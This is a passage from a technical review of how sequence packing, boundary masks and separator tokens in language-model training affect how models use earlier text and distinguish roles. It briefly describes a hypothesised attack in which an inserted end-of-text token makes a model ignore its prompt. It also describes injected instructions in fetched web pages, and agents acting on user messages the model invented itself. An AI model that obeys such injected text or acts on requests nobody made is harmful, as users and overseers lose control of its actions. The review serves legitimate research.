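A boundary mask removes unrelated text, and it also shortens the context. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SkyLadder* that the shorter context may explain much of the benefit. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on sequences of 512 to 16,384 tokens and found that, for the same amount of training text, shorter sequences gave better results under every packing and masking method. The mask gave the best perplexity at every length. But in a masked sequence of 8,192 tokens, fewer than 1% of the contexts reached the full length, so the masked model was in effect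 training on short sequences.

If Zhu and colleagues are right, the mask's success would be weak evidence that unrelated text confuses models. Two other results suggest that shorter contexts are only part of the explanation. One of KORMo's test models had no boundary mask but could attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. That shortened its contexts and left its average where it was, at 43.33%. (A limit of this kind is leaky, because information can travel further back through successive layers.)

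Retrieval-based packing provides stronger evidence that the content of neighboring documents matters, and not just how much text the model can attend to. It doesn't shorten any contexts, yet in the 1.3-billion-parameter models it reduced perplexity about four-fifths as much as the mask did, compared with random packing. Similar documents tend to repeat the same words in clusters, which earlier research had linked to better in-context learning. The mask's benefit doesn't depend on this clustering. The masked and same-source sequences had almost the same amount of it by the paper's measure, but the masked models scored more than five points higher on in-context tasks.

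### When the neighbors are related

Related documents in the same sequence can also teach a model something it wouldn't learn from single documents. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages. At 8,192 tokens, the retrieval-packed model in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* answered 14.5% of them correctly, compared with 12.6% for the masked model and 10.5% for the random-packing model. The order was the same at 2,048 tokens. On nearly every other reading task at 8,192 tokens, the masked model scored highest.

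Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found a similar benefit with machine-rewritten text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rephrasings of each document, always without a boundary mask. In one version, they shuffled the rephrasings among all the other documents. In another, they placed each document's rephrasings one after another, next to the original, with end-of-text tokens between them. A model trained on web text alone would have needed 1.48 times as much of it to match the shuffled version and 1.64 times as much to match the grouped one. Models could also train for longer on the grouped version before the benefit ran out, which Kim and colleagues think accounts for part of the difference.

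Placing the original after its rephrasings worked better than placing it before them. Kim and colleagues suspect that models learn more from recovering a detailed text from a looser version than from the reverse. Both results suggest that their models used the text before an end-of-text token when it helped them predict what came next. The token doesn't mask the earlier text, so a model has to learn from its data how useful that text is, and in this data it was quite useful.

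Trillion Labs, a Korean company, built a training method on the same idea. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on about 8.5 times as much English as Korean. To help the model transfer knowledge from English, the developers put documents in at least two languages into the same sequence and allowed attention between them. The report credits this method with much of the model's performance in Korean, but its ablations vary the training data and vocabulary, not the attention rule, so they cannot show how much the method contributed.

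*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this kind of transfer depends on attention between neighboring samples. It describes models that train on samples in more than one representation and carry over what they learn from one to another. When the researchers blocked attention between samples, performance improved. The transfer came mainly from the parameters that all the samples share. Languages may behave differently, but a model can learn from two kinds of text without attending to both at once.

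### The tests nearest to roles

None of these experiments measured role separation. The models in the mask comparisons were tested right after pretraining, on plain text, with no system or user messages to confuse. The closest test to one of roles was of what Ding and colleagues call context following, in which the prompt contradicts what the model has memorized. In one of the two tests, they replaced the correct answer in a passage with another name, and the model had to answer from the passage.

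The mask raised the average score on these tests from 40.6% to 42.4%. Adding best-fit packing raised it to 46.3%, so keeping documents whole improved the score about twice as much as masking neighboring documents. The combination also helped models follow a length instruction. When asked for a three-sentence summary, the model trained on ordinary unmasked sequences wrote 4.9 sentences on average, and the one trained with best-fit packing and the mask wrote 3.1.

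Ding and colleagues use a toy process to explain why cuts do this kind of damage. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token independently matches the first with probability p and otherwise takes the opposite value. One model trains on whole sequences, and another trains on sequences whose first token has been cut off, so the second model has to infer that token from the ones that remain.

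Suppose p = 0.9 and both models now receive a whole sequence that starts with 0 and then 1. The first model predicts every later token from the opening token, so it gives 0 a probability of 0.9 as the next token. The second model treats the opening token as one more copy of a hidden value. The 0 and the 1 count equally as evidence of that value, so it gives each a probability of 0.5.

A system message is like the opening token in that it comes first and is supposed to govern the rest. By analogy, a model often trained on replies without their system messages might give a system message no more weight than any other text in the conversation. However, real conversations mark the system message with role tags, which the toy process lacks, and nobody in these studies tested the idea by training on cut conversations.

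The 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with 8,192-token sequences passed more than a hundred million document boundaries. With unmasked packing, each boundary was a chance to learn that earlier text had stopped applying. That habit might help a chat model drop an expired instruction, but it might also lead the model to discount a system message that still applies. A masked model gets no such practice. The experiments establish that packing changes how much a model uses or discounts earlier text, but none included text in which one part has authority over another.

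## What the end-of-text and end-of-turn tokens come to mean

A separator token starts training as a list of random numbers, like every other entry in the vocabulary. The model learns when to write the token from positions where it is the target, and what to do after reading it from later positions that can attend to it. A boundary mask doesn't affect the first kind of learning but removes most of the second.

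### Learned and imposed resets

Suppose a recipe comes before a court ruling in an unmasked sequence. A model that still relies on the recipe while predicting the ruling gives too much probability to words like "butter" and too little to words like "appeal". If it gives "appeal" 2% where the ruling alone would have justified 4%, the loss on that word rises by log 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model to discount the recipe, a learned reset for which the end-of-text token is the clearest signal.

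How fully a model learns to reset at the token depends on the training data. Most corpora put unrelated documents side by side, so the model predicts better if it discounts nearly everything before the token. This was not true of Kim and colleagues' data, which grouped rephrasings together. The token comes to mean roughly that the next document is as related to the last one as neighboring documents in the training data usually are.

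Ordinary attention has no direct way to carry out a reset. The score between a word in the ruling and a word in the recipe depends on those two words and the distance between them, not on the end-of-text token in the middle. The model has to reset indirectly. For example, words in the ruling could attend to the end-of-text token in an early layer, which would signal that a new document has begun, and later layers could use that signal to lower the scores of words in the recipe.

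A boundary mask imposes the reset from outside, so the model doesn't have to learn it. Beam, a current example, uses a boundary mask and a loss that skips the first token of each new document. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a single end-of-text token closes each document. If that token counts as part of the document it closes, no later token can attend to it, and the only prediction made at its position is the one the loss skips. No term in the loss then depends on how the model reads the token, so Beam's pretraining teaches it to write end-of-text tokens but not to read them. Such a model's response to one in the middle of a prompt is unpredictable unless later training covers the case.

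Some models are trained partly with a document mask and partly without one. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* examines the training scripts of Olmo 3, an open model. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 6 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, with no mask setting in the scripts, and then on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 65,536 with the mask on. The masked stage, less than 1% of the total, did not train the learned reset any further, but there is no obvious reason it would have undone it.

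### Looking for the reset inside models

Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, trained a language model with 110 million parameters whose attention makes resets easy to see. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which compute attention separately. A head assigns every token a level and also computes a second number, the field, at each position. If the field later falls below a token's level, the head lowers that token's attention score. The amount it adds to the score of token s when token t attends is

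b(t, s) = β · min(0, minᵤ φ(u) − ψ(s)), for u from s + 1 to t

where ψ(s) is the token's level, φ(u) is the field at position u, and β is a strength that the head learns. Because the formula uses the lowest value of the field so far, a token's score can't recover once it has dropped. Liu counts a token as removed when b is below −10, which shrinks its weight by a factor of more than 20,000 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

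Most heads in the trained model (95 of 144) keep only a small share of earlier tokens. In these heads, the average token removes about one earlier token, so the number kept stays about the same. The end-of-text token removes 15. Some capitalized words with no space before them, which usually open a line, remove between 4.5 and 8.2. The model therefore also partly resets at certain line openings, without any special token.

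Nine heads specialize in documents, keeping at least 80% of the tokens within a document and at most 5% across a boundary. In every layer, attention to earlier documents averaged between 0.2% and 10%, compared with 42% if attention had been spread evenly.

This is the most direct observation of a reset available, but it comes from one small model whose attention was designed for forgetting. The counts of specialized heads and the attention averages come from exploratory checks on only 12 stretches of text. The model probably trained without a boundary mask, since a mask would have hidden the previous document and its heads would not have needed to learn to drop it. If so, the result shows that the training signal is strong enough to produce a reset when the architecture makes one easy, whereas ordinary transformers have to produce one indirectly.

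*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a paper on text that models memorize, hypothesizes that packing teaches ordinary models to reset as well, ignoring all earlier tokens when they reach an end-of-text token. Someone who could insert the token into a prompt might then get the model to ignore the prompt and start a new document. OpenAI prevents this by not accepting the token from API users.

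The paper's evidence comes from Meta's LLaMA 7B, which opens each sequence with a beginning-of-sequence token. On one kind of abnormal input, but not on ordinary text, the query vectors in the last layer quickly came to resemble that token's query. The paper calls its explanation speculation, and the evidence for it is thin. A later position with the same query as the opening token can still make a different prediction, because it can attend to the whole prompt while the opening token can attend only to itself. There was also no masked model for comparison, so the resemblance may be unrelated to packing. The word "all" in the hypothesis is too strong, given how much unmasked models still attend to the previous document.

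The line-break version of the distraction test in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* helps to separate the effect of the token from the effect of the text around it. Line breaks occur throughout documents, so they are weak evidence that earlier text no longer matters. The masked model was the least distracted overall, and the retrieval-packed model was again the least distracted of the unmasked ones.

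The retrieval-packed model's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on the token. The model may have learned to judge from the text itself whether an earlier passage is relevant, which would make sense since its training put similar documents together. But this comparison is between different models, and measuring the token's contribution would require testing how distracted the same unmasked model is with each separator.

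### Dialogues packed without a mask on purpose

*Diffusion LLM with Native Variable Generation Lengths* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out the boundary mask to teach a model what the end-of-text token is for. The paper uses diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks, fill in several at a time and attend in both directions. The number of blanks is normally set in advance, so the model needs a way to mark where its answer stops.

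Two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, made opposite errors in ending their responses. When asked why the sky is blue by day and red at sunset, the base version answered and then continued into unrelated text, including "You are a helpful assistant", a common opening for a system message. The version fine-tuned on instructions filled the blanks with end-of-text tokens, working backwards from the last one, until there was no room for an answer.

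Yang and colleagues made two changes to fine-tuning. Ordinary diffusion training blanks out response tokens at random, but they always blanked out the end-of-text token, so the model had to predict it every time. They thought this alone might teach the model to put the token at the end of the first block of text, whatever the text was. So they also joined randomly chosen dialogues into sequences of 8,192 tokens, with end-of-text tokens between them, and let every token attend to all the dialogues in the same sequence. This was meant to teach the model that the token belongs where one context ends and an unrelated one begins.

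The model learned where to stop. It scored 77.4% on a benchmark of school math problems when it chose its own stopping point, and 77.8% with a fixed space of 1,024 tokens. With a fixed space of only 64 tokens it scored 12.4%, so stopping too early would have clearly lowered its score.

Yang and colleagues also report, with some surprise, that packing unrelated dialogues together did not degrade performance. This is harder to judge because their main comparison was with LLaDA's existing instruction-tuned version, which scored 77.5% on the same problems. A copy of their own model trained with a boundary mask would have been a better comparison. The training may also have been easier than it looks. The model could attend to the right, and the next dialogue's prompt was never blanked out, so the start of an unrelated prompt usually showed where the boundary was. When the model is in use, no prompt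 follows the answer to provide this cue.

An ordinary chat model can't look ahead like this. It predicts whether to stop based on the reply so far, and leaving out the mask would mainly change what it does after the token. In this training data, an end-of-text token always separated unrelated dialogues, so the earlier text was never relevant to what followed. If a chat product then put the same token after every reply, the model might give too little weight to the first exchange when answering the second. This is an inference that the paper's benchmarks don't test, because they pose separate questions rather than conversations.

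### Chapter headings and role tags

Chapter headings also mark boundaries within a book. The main experiment in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* tests which part of a heading a model uses. It used three versions of the same books: one with headings in Markdown (a simple formatting code that puts a "#" before a heading), one with the same words on their own line without the "#", and one without the headings. Five base models then predicted the same later passages of ordinary prose in each version.

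Deleting the headings made the prose harder to predict for all five. The table gives the increase in loss in thousandths per byte of text, with 95% intervals. It covers only books whose headings are bare labels like "Chapter IV", because deleting a descriptive title would also remove content.

| Base model | Increase in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.77 |
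| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.20 to 1.01 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.58 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.46 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

Replacing the Markdown heading with a bare line made no detectable difference for any of the five models. A sixth model, SmolLM3, added later, also needed the headings, but it predicted prose slightly better after the bare version than after the Markdown one.

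The average increases are small because the effect is concentrated right after the boundary. Across *Moby-Dick*, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss rose by 33.5 thousandths per byte over the first 16 tokens of a chapter. At about four bytes per token, that makes a typical token about an eighth less probable. The increase fell to 3 thousandths between the 65th and 256th tokens, and beyond about 1,000 tokens it was indistinguishable from zero. By then the model had apparently picked up from the prose the information that the heading would have provided.

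Like chapter headings, role tags are announcements, but their exact form clearly matters for a finished chat model, which does far worse with another model's markers. This is probably because base models are trained on chapter headings in many notations, while a chat model learns its role tags in one notation during fine-tuning. When a designer chooses tags before fine-tuning, one consistent set is probably about as good as another.

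The fading is more worrying if it carries over to roles. A model reading a novel soon recovers from a missing heading, because it can recognize a new scene from its content. But the software assigns a message's role, and the content can suggest the wrong one. A web page that a model has fetched may run to many thousands of tokens, and the tag at its start has to apply to all of them. If the tag's influence faded as a heading's does, the model would increasingly judge the role from how the text sounds, and it could mistake a sentence deep in the page for a user's request if it was written like one. This is an inference from an experiment on novels and essays, which measured how hard the text was to predict and didn't test text with different levels of authority.

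### What the end-of-turn token should leave in place

The end-of-turn token has to mean something different from the end-of-text token. After "hello" in the cat conversation, the speaker changes but "You are a cat." still applies. A model that treated the end-of-turn token as a reset would ignore its system message as soon as the first turn ended.

Separate tokens distinguish the end of a turn from the end of a conversation. Some templates instead end each of the assistant's replies with the same token that ends the conversation. If a conversation has k replies on average, only one in k of these tokens marks the end of the context. With five replies, the system message still applies after 80% of them.

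In unmasked packing, the model has to work out from the text that comes next whether a new conversation has started. A new system message would show that it has, but many training conversations have no system message, and without one a different user's first question looks much like the same user's next question. A boundary mask prevents this confusion if the software puts the boundaries in the right places, which the Megatron-LM setup described in *Compass-v3* did not.

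### When a model never learns to stop

The loss mask determines whether a model learns to write the end-of-turn token. The effect is visible in the scores that the model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. At a position that counts toward the loss, one step of training changes the score of token v in proportion to

1 − p(v) if v is the correct next token

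−p(v) if it is not

where p(v) is the probability that the model gave to v. The correct token's score goes up and all the others go down. If the loss mask leaves out every end-of-turn token, that token is never the correct answer at a position that counts. Training then only pushes its score down, weakly where the token was already improbable and hardest where the model was most inclined to stop.

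Padding can accidentally keep a model from learning when to stop. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025), a paper on models that label parts of sentences, says that if the end-of-sequence token is used as padding, the model "would never learn when to stop generating text", because the loss ignores padding. For Llama 2 and Mistral models, the researchers therefore padded with the token for unknown text and kept the end-of-sequence token in the loss. They report no experiment on what happens when the end-of-sequence token is used as padding.

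The error arises when software recognizes padding by its token number, because a genuine end token and a filler token then look identical. Suppose that the cat conversation has four padding tokens after it and that the loss should count everything from the reply to the end-of-text token. The choice of padding token changes what the model learns:

| Padding token | "Hello there!" (positions 20–22) | End-of-turn token (23) | End-of-text token (24) | Padding (25–28) |
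|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate token | counts | counts | counts | ignored |
| The end-of-text token | counts | counts | ignored | ignored |
| The end-of-turn token | counts | ignored | counts | ignored |

The second choice is fairly harmless for a chat model, since the software can end the reply at the end-of-turn token. With the third, the model learns to write "Hello there!" but isn't trained to stop there. Packing removes most of the padding, but the error remains if the software still ignores every token with the padding number, because it then ignores the real end tokens in a packed sequence too.

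A model that doesn't stop after its reply may well write the user's next message. The explanation is inferred from how training works. If the loss counts only the assistant's text, fine-tuning doesn't teach the model what follows a finished reply, so the model relies on what it learned in pretraining. Much of the pretraining text that looks like a finished reply comes from dialogue transcripts, where the other person speaks next. The model may therefore write "User:" and make up a message. The LLaDA base model's drift into "You are a helpful assistant" is a related example, though that model had no chat fine-tuning and the text resembles a system message.

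A model that has learned to stop and to distinguish the roles can still produce similar output if the software running it uses the wrong stopping rule. When the loss covers the whole conversation, the model is also trained to write the user's turns, including their role tags. It correctly ends its reply with an end-of-turn token, but if the software stops generation only at an end-of-text token, the model continues with a start-of-turn token, the word "user" and an invented message, which it then answers.

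When a model invents a user message with genuine user tags, it can't distinguish that message from a real one, so an agent with access to tools might carry out a request that nobody made, even with perfect role separation. If the model only writes "User:" as ordinary text, the message is still inside the assistant's turn, and a model that obeys it has failed to separate its own words from the user's.

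## Packing conversations in fine-tuning

A model learns its chat template during fine-tuning, so packing at this stage could directly affect how it learns roles. Packing also avoids a lot of padding, because most conversations are short. According to *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, more than 95% of the fine-tuning tokens would have been padding if each sequence of 65,536 tokens had held one example. With best-fit packing, the average sequence had fewer than three padding tokens.

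### Two chats that look like one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru and gets the answer "Lima". A different person opens a new chat with "How many people live there?", forgetting to name the place, and the assistant asks which place they mean. Let Q₁ and A₁ be the first question and answer, Q₂ and A₂ the second, and E a token that ends each exchange. Packing the two chats together gives

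Q₁ A₁ E Q₂ A₂ E

which has exactly the form of one conversation with two turns. With a boundary mask, the second answer adds −log p(A₂ | Q₂) to the loss. Without one, it adds

−log p(A₂ | Q₁, A₁, Q₂)

and the model learns to ask "which place?" right after an exchange about Lima. In a real conversation, that would be a bad reply.

Most neighboring chats are less awkward. A question about candle wax makes sense on its own, and the exchange about Lima doesn't help answer it. But if every training chat has only one turn, the text before a question never helps, and a model can ignore it without making worse predictions.

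Unless a separate end-of-text token or a new system message marks the boundary, the model has only the content to go by.

Concatenate-and-cut also leaves some replies without their question or system message. In a longer version of the cat conversation, the cut may fall between two turns. The next sequence then opens with a properly tagged question and an answer in the voice of a cat, but without "You are a cat." This looks like a complete chat with no system message, so the model learns to talk like a cat without being told to.

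### Padding and packing compared

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Packing Analysis*, compared padding with two kinds of packing in fine-tuning. (A different group wrote *The Illusion of Role Separation*.) They trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations, using sequences of 4,096 tokens. Their "random packing" is concatenate-and-cut. Their "greedy packing" sorts conversations by length and keeps each one whole if it fits in a sequence. One caption in the published paper swaps the two names, but the text uses them consistently.

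The table gives their scores on IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as writing more than 800 words.

| Dataset | Parameters | Padding | Random packing | Greedy packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat GPT-4, 69,000 conversations | 8 billion | 56.0 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
| | 70 billion | 51.8 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| TULU, 326,000 | 8 billion | 41.8 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| | 70 billion | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
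| WildChat, 652,000 | 8 billion | 51.4 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| | 70 billion | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| Open-source mixture, 1.2 million | 8 billion | 48.4 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| | 70 billion | 54.3 | 55.9 | 56.8 |

Greedy packing had the best score in all eight rows. It also beat padding every time on the average of six benchmarks, which included IFEval and tests of knowledge, math and programming. Random packing beat padding in only some rows. With 500 prompts, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so many of the individual gaps could be chance, but greedy packing's lead in all eight rows is less likely to be.

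The largest gap between greedy packing and padding may be due to a padding run that went badly. On the GPT-4 conversations, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 12.6 points higher with greedy packing than with padding, but with padding it scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter model. On the other three datasets, the larger model scored 1.4 to 5.7 points higher with greedy packing than with padding.

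*Packing Analysis* concludes that packing's advantage over padding grows with model size, but its results differ by dataset. As model size increased, greedy packing's average lead on the six benchmarks grew from 1.0 to 4.4 points with the GPT-4 conversations but shrank from 1.9 to 0.9 with the full WildChat data.

*Packing Analysis* almost certainly packed conversations without a boundary mask. Both the published paper and the 2024 preprint mention a loss mask that counts the assistant's text, but neither mentions a boundary mask. The paper credits packing's success partly to the variety of "contextual combinations" in each sequence, which a boundary mask would hide from the model. The preprint argues that the end-of-sequence token lets the model tell neighboring samples apart. But the paper's notation puts the same token between the turns of a single conversation, so the token alone can't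 show that a new conversation has begun.

### Do the cuts explain the difference?

According to *Packing Analysis*, greedy packing beats random packing because it keeps conversations whole. The number of training steps allows a rough check of how often random packing cuts conversations. For a given model, every step used the same number of sequences (128 for the smaller model and 64 for the larger one). Each sequence held one conversation under padding and had about one cut under random packing, so dividing the steps for random packing by the steps for padding gives roughly the number of cuts per conversation. This was 0.37 on the GPT-4 conversations, 0.29 on the full WildChat data, 0.21 on TULU and 0.16 on the largest dataset.

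If cuts caused the damage, greedy packing's lead over random packing should be largest on the datasets with the most cuts. For the smaller model, the lead on IFEval was largest (5.6 points) on the dataset with the most cuts and smallest (2.0 points) on the one with the fewest. But for the larger model, the lead was largest on TULU, which had the second-fewest cuts. These results only weakly support the explanation.

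On the GPT-4 conversations, random packing took 728 steps and greedy packing took 492. Random packing joins conversations and cuts them into sequences without gaps, so it should need the fewest sequences if both methods use the same text. Greedy packing probably needed fewer because it discarded everything past a conversation's first 4,096 tokens, while random packing carried the excess into the next sequence. If so, the models trained on different amounts of text, and greedy packing's lead may be partly due to the text it left out.

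Hugging Face's developers earlier found that packing hurt performance, and *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, suggests that this may be because their setup cut long examples into pieces. This is a guess about another group's result, but it fits the comparison of greedy and random packing. In the study's own experiments, packing that kept short examples whole had mixed effects compared with no packing. The score on a set of 500 math problems rose from 77.6 to 79.6, while the score on the 2024 AIME, a harder math competition, fell from 22.0 to 18.7.

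*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that its developers discarded a fine-tuning run because of an error in how they split data points, then rebuilt the dataset. The paper doesn't describe how the error changed the model's behavior.

### When every chat has one turn

*Packing Analysis* calls packed one-turn chats "fake" multi-turn conversations and tests their effect. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 200,000 one-turn chats from the public dataset OpenHermes 2.5, with and without packing. The packed model did significantly worse on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with four solved examples in each prompt. Adding a 1/40 to 1/20 share of multi-turn conversations to the data was enough to bring the score back to normal.

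The paper's explanation is that packs of one-turn chats make a model worse at using context, so it benefits less from the solved examples. Multi-turn conversations give it practice at deciding when earlier text matters.

Surprisingly, so little multi-turn data was enough. If one chat in twenty has two turns and the rest have one, only about one question in 21 in the packed data continues the conversation before it. A model that learned only how often earlier text is relevant would still mostly ignore that text.

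A difference in the size of the errors may explain this. A model can't answer "make it shorter" without the previous turn, so ignoring that turn adds a lot to the loss, while attending to an irrelevant exchange about Lima may add very little. A few real follow-ups could therefore outweigh many fake ones. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't measure loss separately for the two kinds of turn, and the multi-turn conversations also added new content.

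The drop did not appear when the researchers repeated the test on an internal dataset of 200,000 one-turn chats. They attributed this to the quality of the data but had not yet tested that explanation. So packing one-turn chats doesn't always harm a model's use of context, and it's unclear what determines whether it does.

Datasets like these are not unusual. *TurnWise* (2026) describes the chat data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 as primarily single-turn. It builds artificial conversations of two to eight user turns from the same source by putting paraphrases of a question, or related questions, before the original. These turns were also generated separately, but the earlier ones are related to the last, whereas randomly packed turns usually are not.

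### Fewer updates at the same learning rate

Packing also changed how often the model's parameters were updated. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter model, trained for four passes over the GPT-4 conversations. The last column is calculated from the step counts.

| Method | Updates | Training time | Conversations per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1,964 | 1,189 seconds | 128 |
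| Random packing | 728 | 445 seconds | about 345 |
| Greedy packing | 492 | 308 seconds | about 511 |

The learning rate was the same for all three. With Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for fine-tuning, how far each update moves the parameters depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on how many examples the update averages over. A model that makes a quarter as many updates therefore tends to stay closer to the base model. If the padded models were overtrained on this small dataset, packing could have improved scores just by training the models less. The poor score of the padded 70-billion model would fit that explanation.

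Too few updates might also explain the drop on MATH, since one-turn chats are short and many fit in a sequence, but the recovery is evidence against this. Making one conversation in twenty multi-turn would add perhaps 10 or 15% to the number of updates, even if those conversations were three or four times as long. That seems too little to restore the score, so the better explanation is still that the model learned something about context.

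The researchers also tested the common rule of multiplying the learning rate by k when the batch becomes k times larger. On TULU, IFEval scores followed the rule with padding but not with random packing. *Packing Analysis* attributes the failure to the varying number of conversations in each pack. But that variation should mostly average out over a batch of 128 packs, and a batch twice as large would still hold about twice as many conversations. Perhaps a simpler reason is that packing had already raised the number of conversations per update to about 610, and the rule tends to fail for large batches.

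Packing can change the learning rate, because training usually lowers it on a schedule based on the number of updates. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, packs 400,000 fine-tuning records into sequences of 128,000 tokens. It notes that this results in far fewer updates than the number of records would suggest, and that the learning rate falls according to this smaller number. A fair comparison of padding and packing would therefore have to tune the learning rate separately for each.

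### Long and short conversations in the loss

A batch can also give the same conversations different weights, depending on how the software averages the loss. Let nᵢ be the number of answer tokens in conversation i and Sᵢ the sum of their losses. If each of K conversations has its own sequence and counts equally, the loss is

L = (1/K) Σᵢ Sᵢ / nᵢ

If the software instead averages within each of P packs and then across packs, the loss is

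L = (1/P) Σₚ (Σᵢ Sᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ)

where the inner sums run over the conversations in pack p. A third option is to divide the total loss by the total number of answer tokens in the batch.

Suppose that one conversation has an answer of 900 tokens and fills a pack, while two with answers of 60 and 40 tokens share another. Their weights in the loss are:

| Averaging | 900-token answer | 60-token answer | 40-token answer |
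|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per conversation | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Within packs, then across packs | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Over all answer tokens | 90% | 6% | 4% |

Under the middle rule, a short conversation loses weight when it shares a pack with a long one. If all three conversations were in a single pack, the 40-token answer would count for 4% instead of 20%. A boundary mask doesn't change this, because it doesn't affect how the software averages the loss.

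In *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested a correction that gives every conversation equal weight. It changed scores by less than two points in either direction compared with ordinary random packing. However, their datasets were mostly short examples, and the correction was designed for long ones. Shapourian and colleagues average over all the answer tokens in each update and accept that long answers count for more. They found this better than including the questions in the loss, but they don't report a comparison with equal weights.

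The weighting could affect how well a model learns roles. If a 20-token reply that declines to follow an instruction in a web page shares a batch with a 1,980-token essay, averaging the loss over tokens gives the reply 1% of the weight. A dataset could therefore contain many such replies and still train the model on them only weakly, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### The same packing with and without a mask

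Dong and colleagues made the comparison that *Packing Analysis* lacks. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on random packs, with and without a boundary mask. The mask shouldn't affect the number of updates. They ran every test five times and trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory.

On general questions, programming and school math, the mask hardly mattered. None of the nine pairs of scores differed by more than 1.1 points.

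A test on census records gave a very different result. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education and other details. They tested it with 0, 4 or 32 solved examples in the prompt.

| Training | No examples | 4 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 78% | 67% | 54% |
| Random packing, no mask | 76% | 50% | 50% |
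| Random packing with mask | 78% | 65% | 56% |
| Threshold filtering packing, no mask | 80% | 81% | 78% |

Without the mask, accuracy with four examples was 50% in all five runs. The model seems to have given the same answer for every person. With the mask, it did about as well as the padded model. This comparison is the best available evidence that fake turns, and not just fewer updates, can change how a model responds to earlier exchanges.

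The four examples must have disrupted the model's predictions, because if it had simply learned to ignore them, its accuracy would have stayed near the 76% it reached with none. The experiment doesn't show how the examples did this. They also made the padded and masked models less accurate, but by a smaller amount.

The collapse also didn't happen on other tests. On the school math problems, which came with four solved examples, Llama 3 scored 62.1% without the mask and 62.5% with it. On detecting toxic comments, the unmasked model did slightly better than the masked one when the prompt had examples (73% against 71% with four), but worse when it had none (78% against 84%).

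### Packing related examples

The last row of the table shows threshold filtering packing, the method Dong and colleagues propose. It places related examples next to each other and lets the model attend to all of them. An embedding model first turns each instruction into a vector, so that similar instructions have nearby vectors. Starting from one example, the method repeatedly moves to the nearest example it hasn't used yet, skipping any that are too close to the last few. It then cuts the resulting path into packs.

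The skipping matters because a model could copy from a nearly identical neighbor. A simpler method, which packs each example with its nearest neighbors, also repeats popular examples, and one programming exercise ended up in 94 packs. The table compares the methods on school math problems.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 26.2% | 61.8% | 59.7% |
| Random packing, no mask | 26.1% | 62.1% | 59.1% |
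| Random packing with mask | 26.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| Nearest neighbors | 29.3% | 59.5% | 57.2% |
| Threshold filtering packing | 33.6% | 66.7% | 64.1% |

These gains of roughly 4 to 7 points over masked packing are much larger than any gain from masking. As with retrieval-based packing in pretraining, attention across boundaries seems to help when the neighboring text is useful. But the math results may overstate the method's benefit, because a pack of related math problems with solutions closely resembles the test prompt, which contains four solved problems before the one to answer. This resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since the method also beat masked packing by 3 to 5 points on programming problems without examples in the prompt.

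The experiments trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the same kind of task. A general chat model would train on many sorts of conversation, often with different system messages, and related packing could place customer-service chats for two different companies side by side. The model would then benefit from attending to the other company's conversation, including its instructions. This might improve its answers in training but make it worse at telling which system message applies. The experiments did not test for this effect.

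### Hiding real turns from each other

Shapourian and colleagues trained ZAYA1-VL, a model for images and text, on examples that each contain several questions about the same images. They used a method they call conversation masking, which hides the earlier questions and answers from the later ones even though all of them belong to one example. They kept the boundary mask between examples on throughout.

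Conversation masking had no consistent benefit when the researchers applied it to every such example, and they considered earlier turns useful for learning to reason across a conversation, so they chose to hide those turns half the time. They raised this to 70% for tasks that require locating objects in an image, because an earlier answer can reveal the number of objects or their positions. They don't publish scores for these comparisons. Their choice still fits the pattern in the other experiments, where the value of earlier text depends on whether it helps with the next answer in a way that will also work after training.

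### Masks in current practice

By 2026, a boundary mask was common in published fine-tuning setups. *NSP* (2026), a paper on faster training with sequences of different lengths, calls masked packing the standard choice for long contexts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for fine-tuning in general. *Accordion* (2026), which describes a model that can run at several depths, keeps packed conversations separate and restarts the position numbers for each one. None of these works compares fine-tuning with and without the mask, and no other fine-tuning experiment from 2026 appears to.

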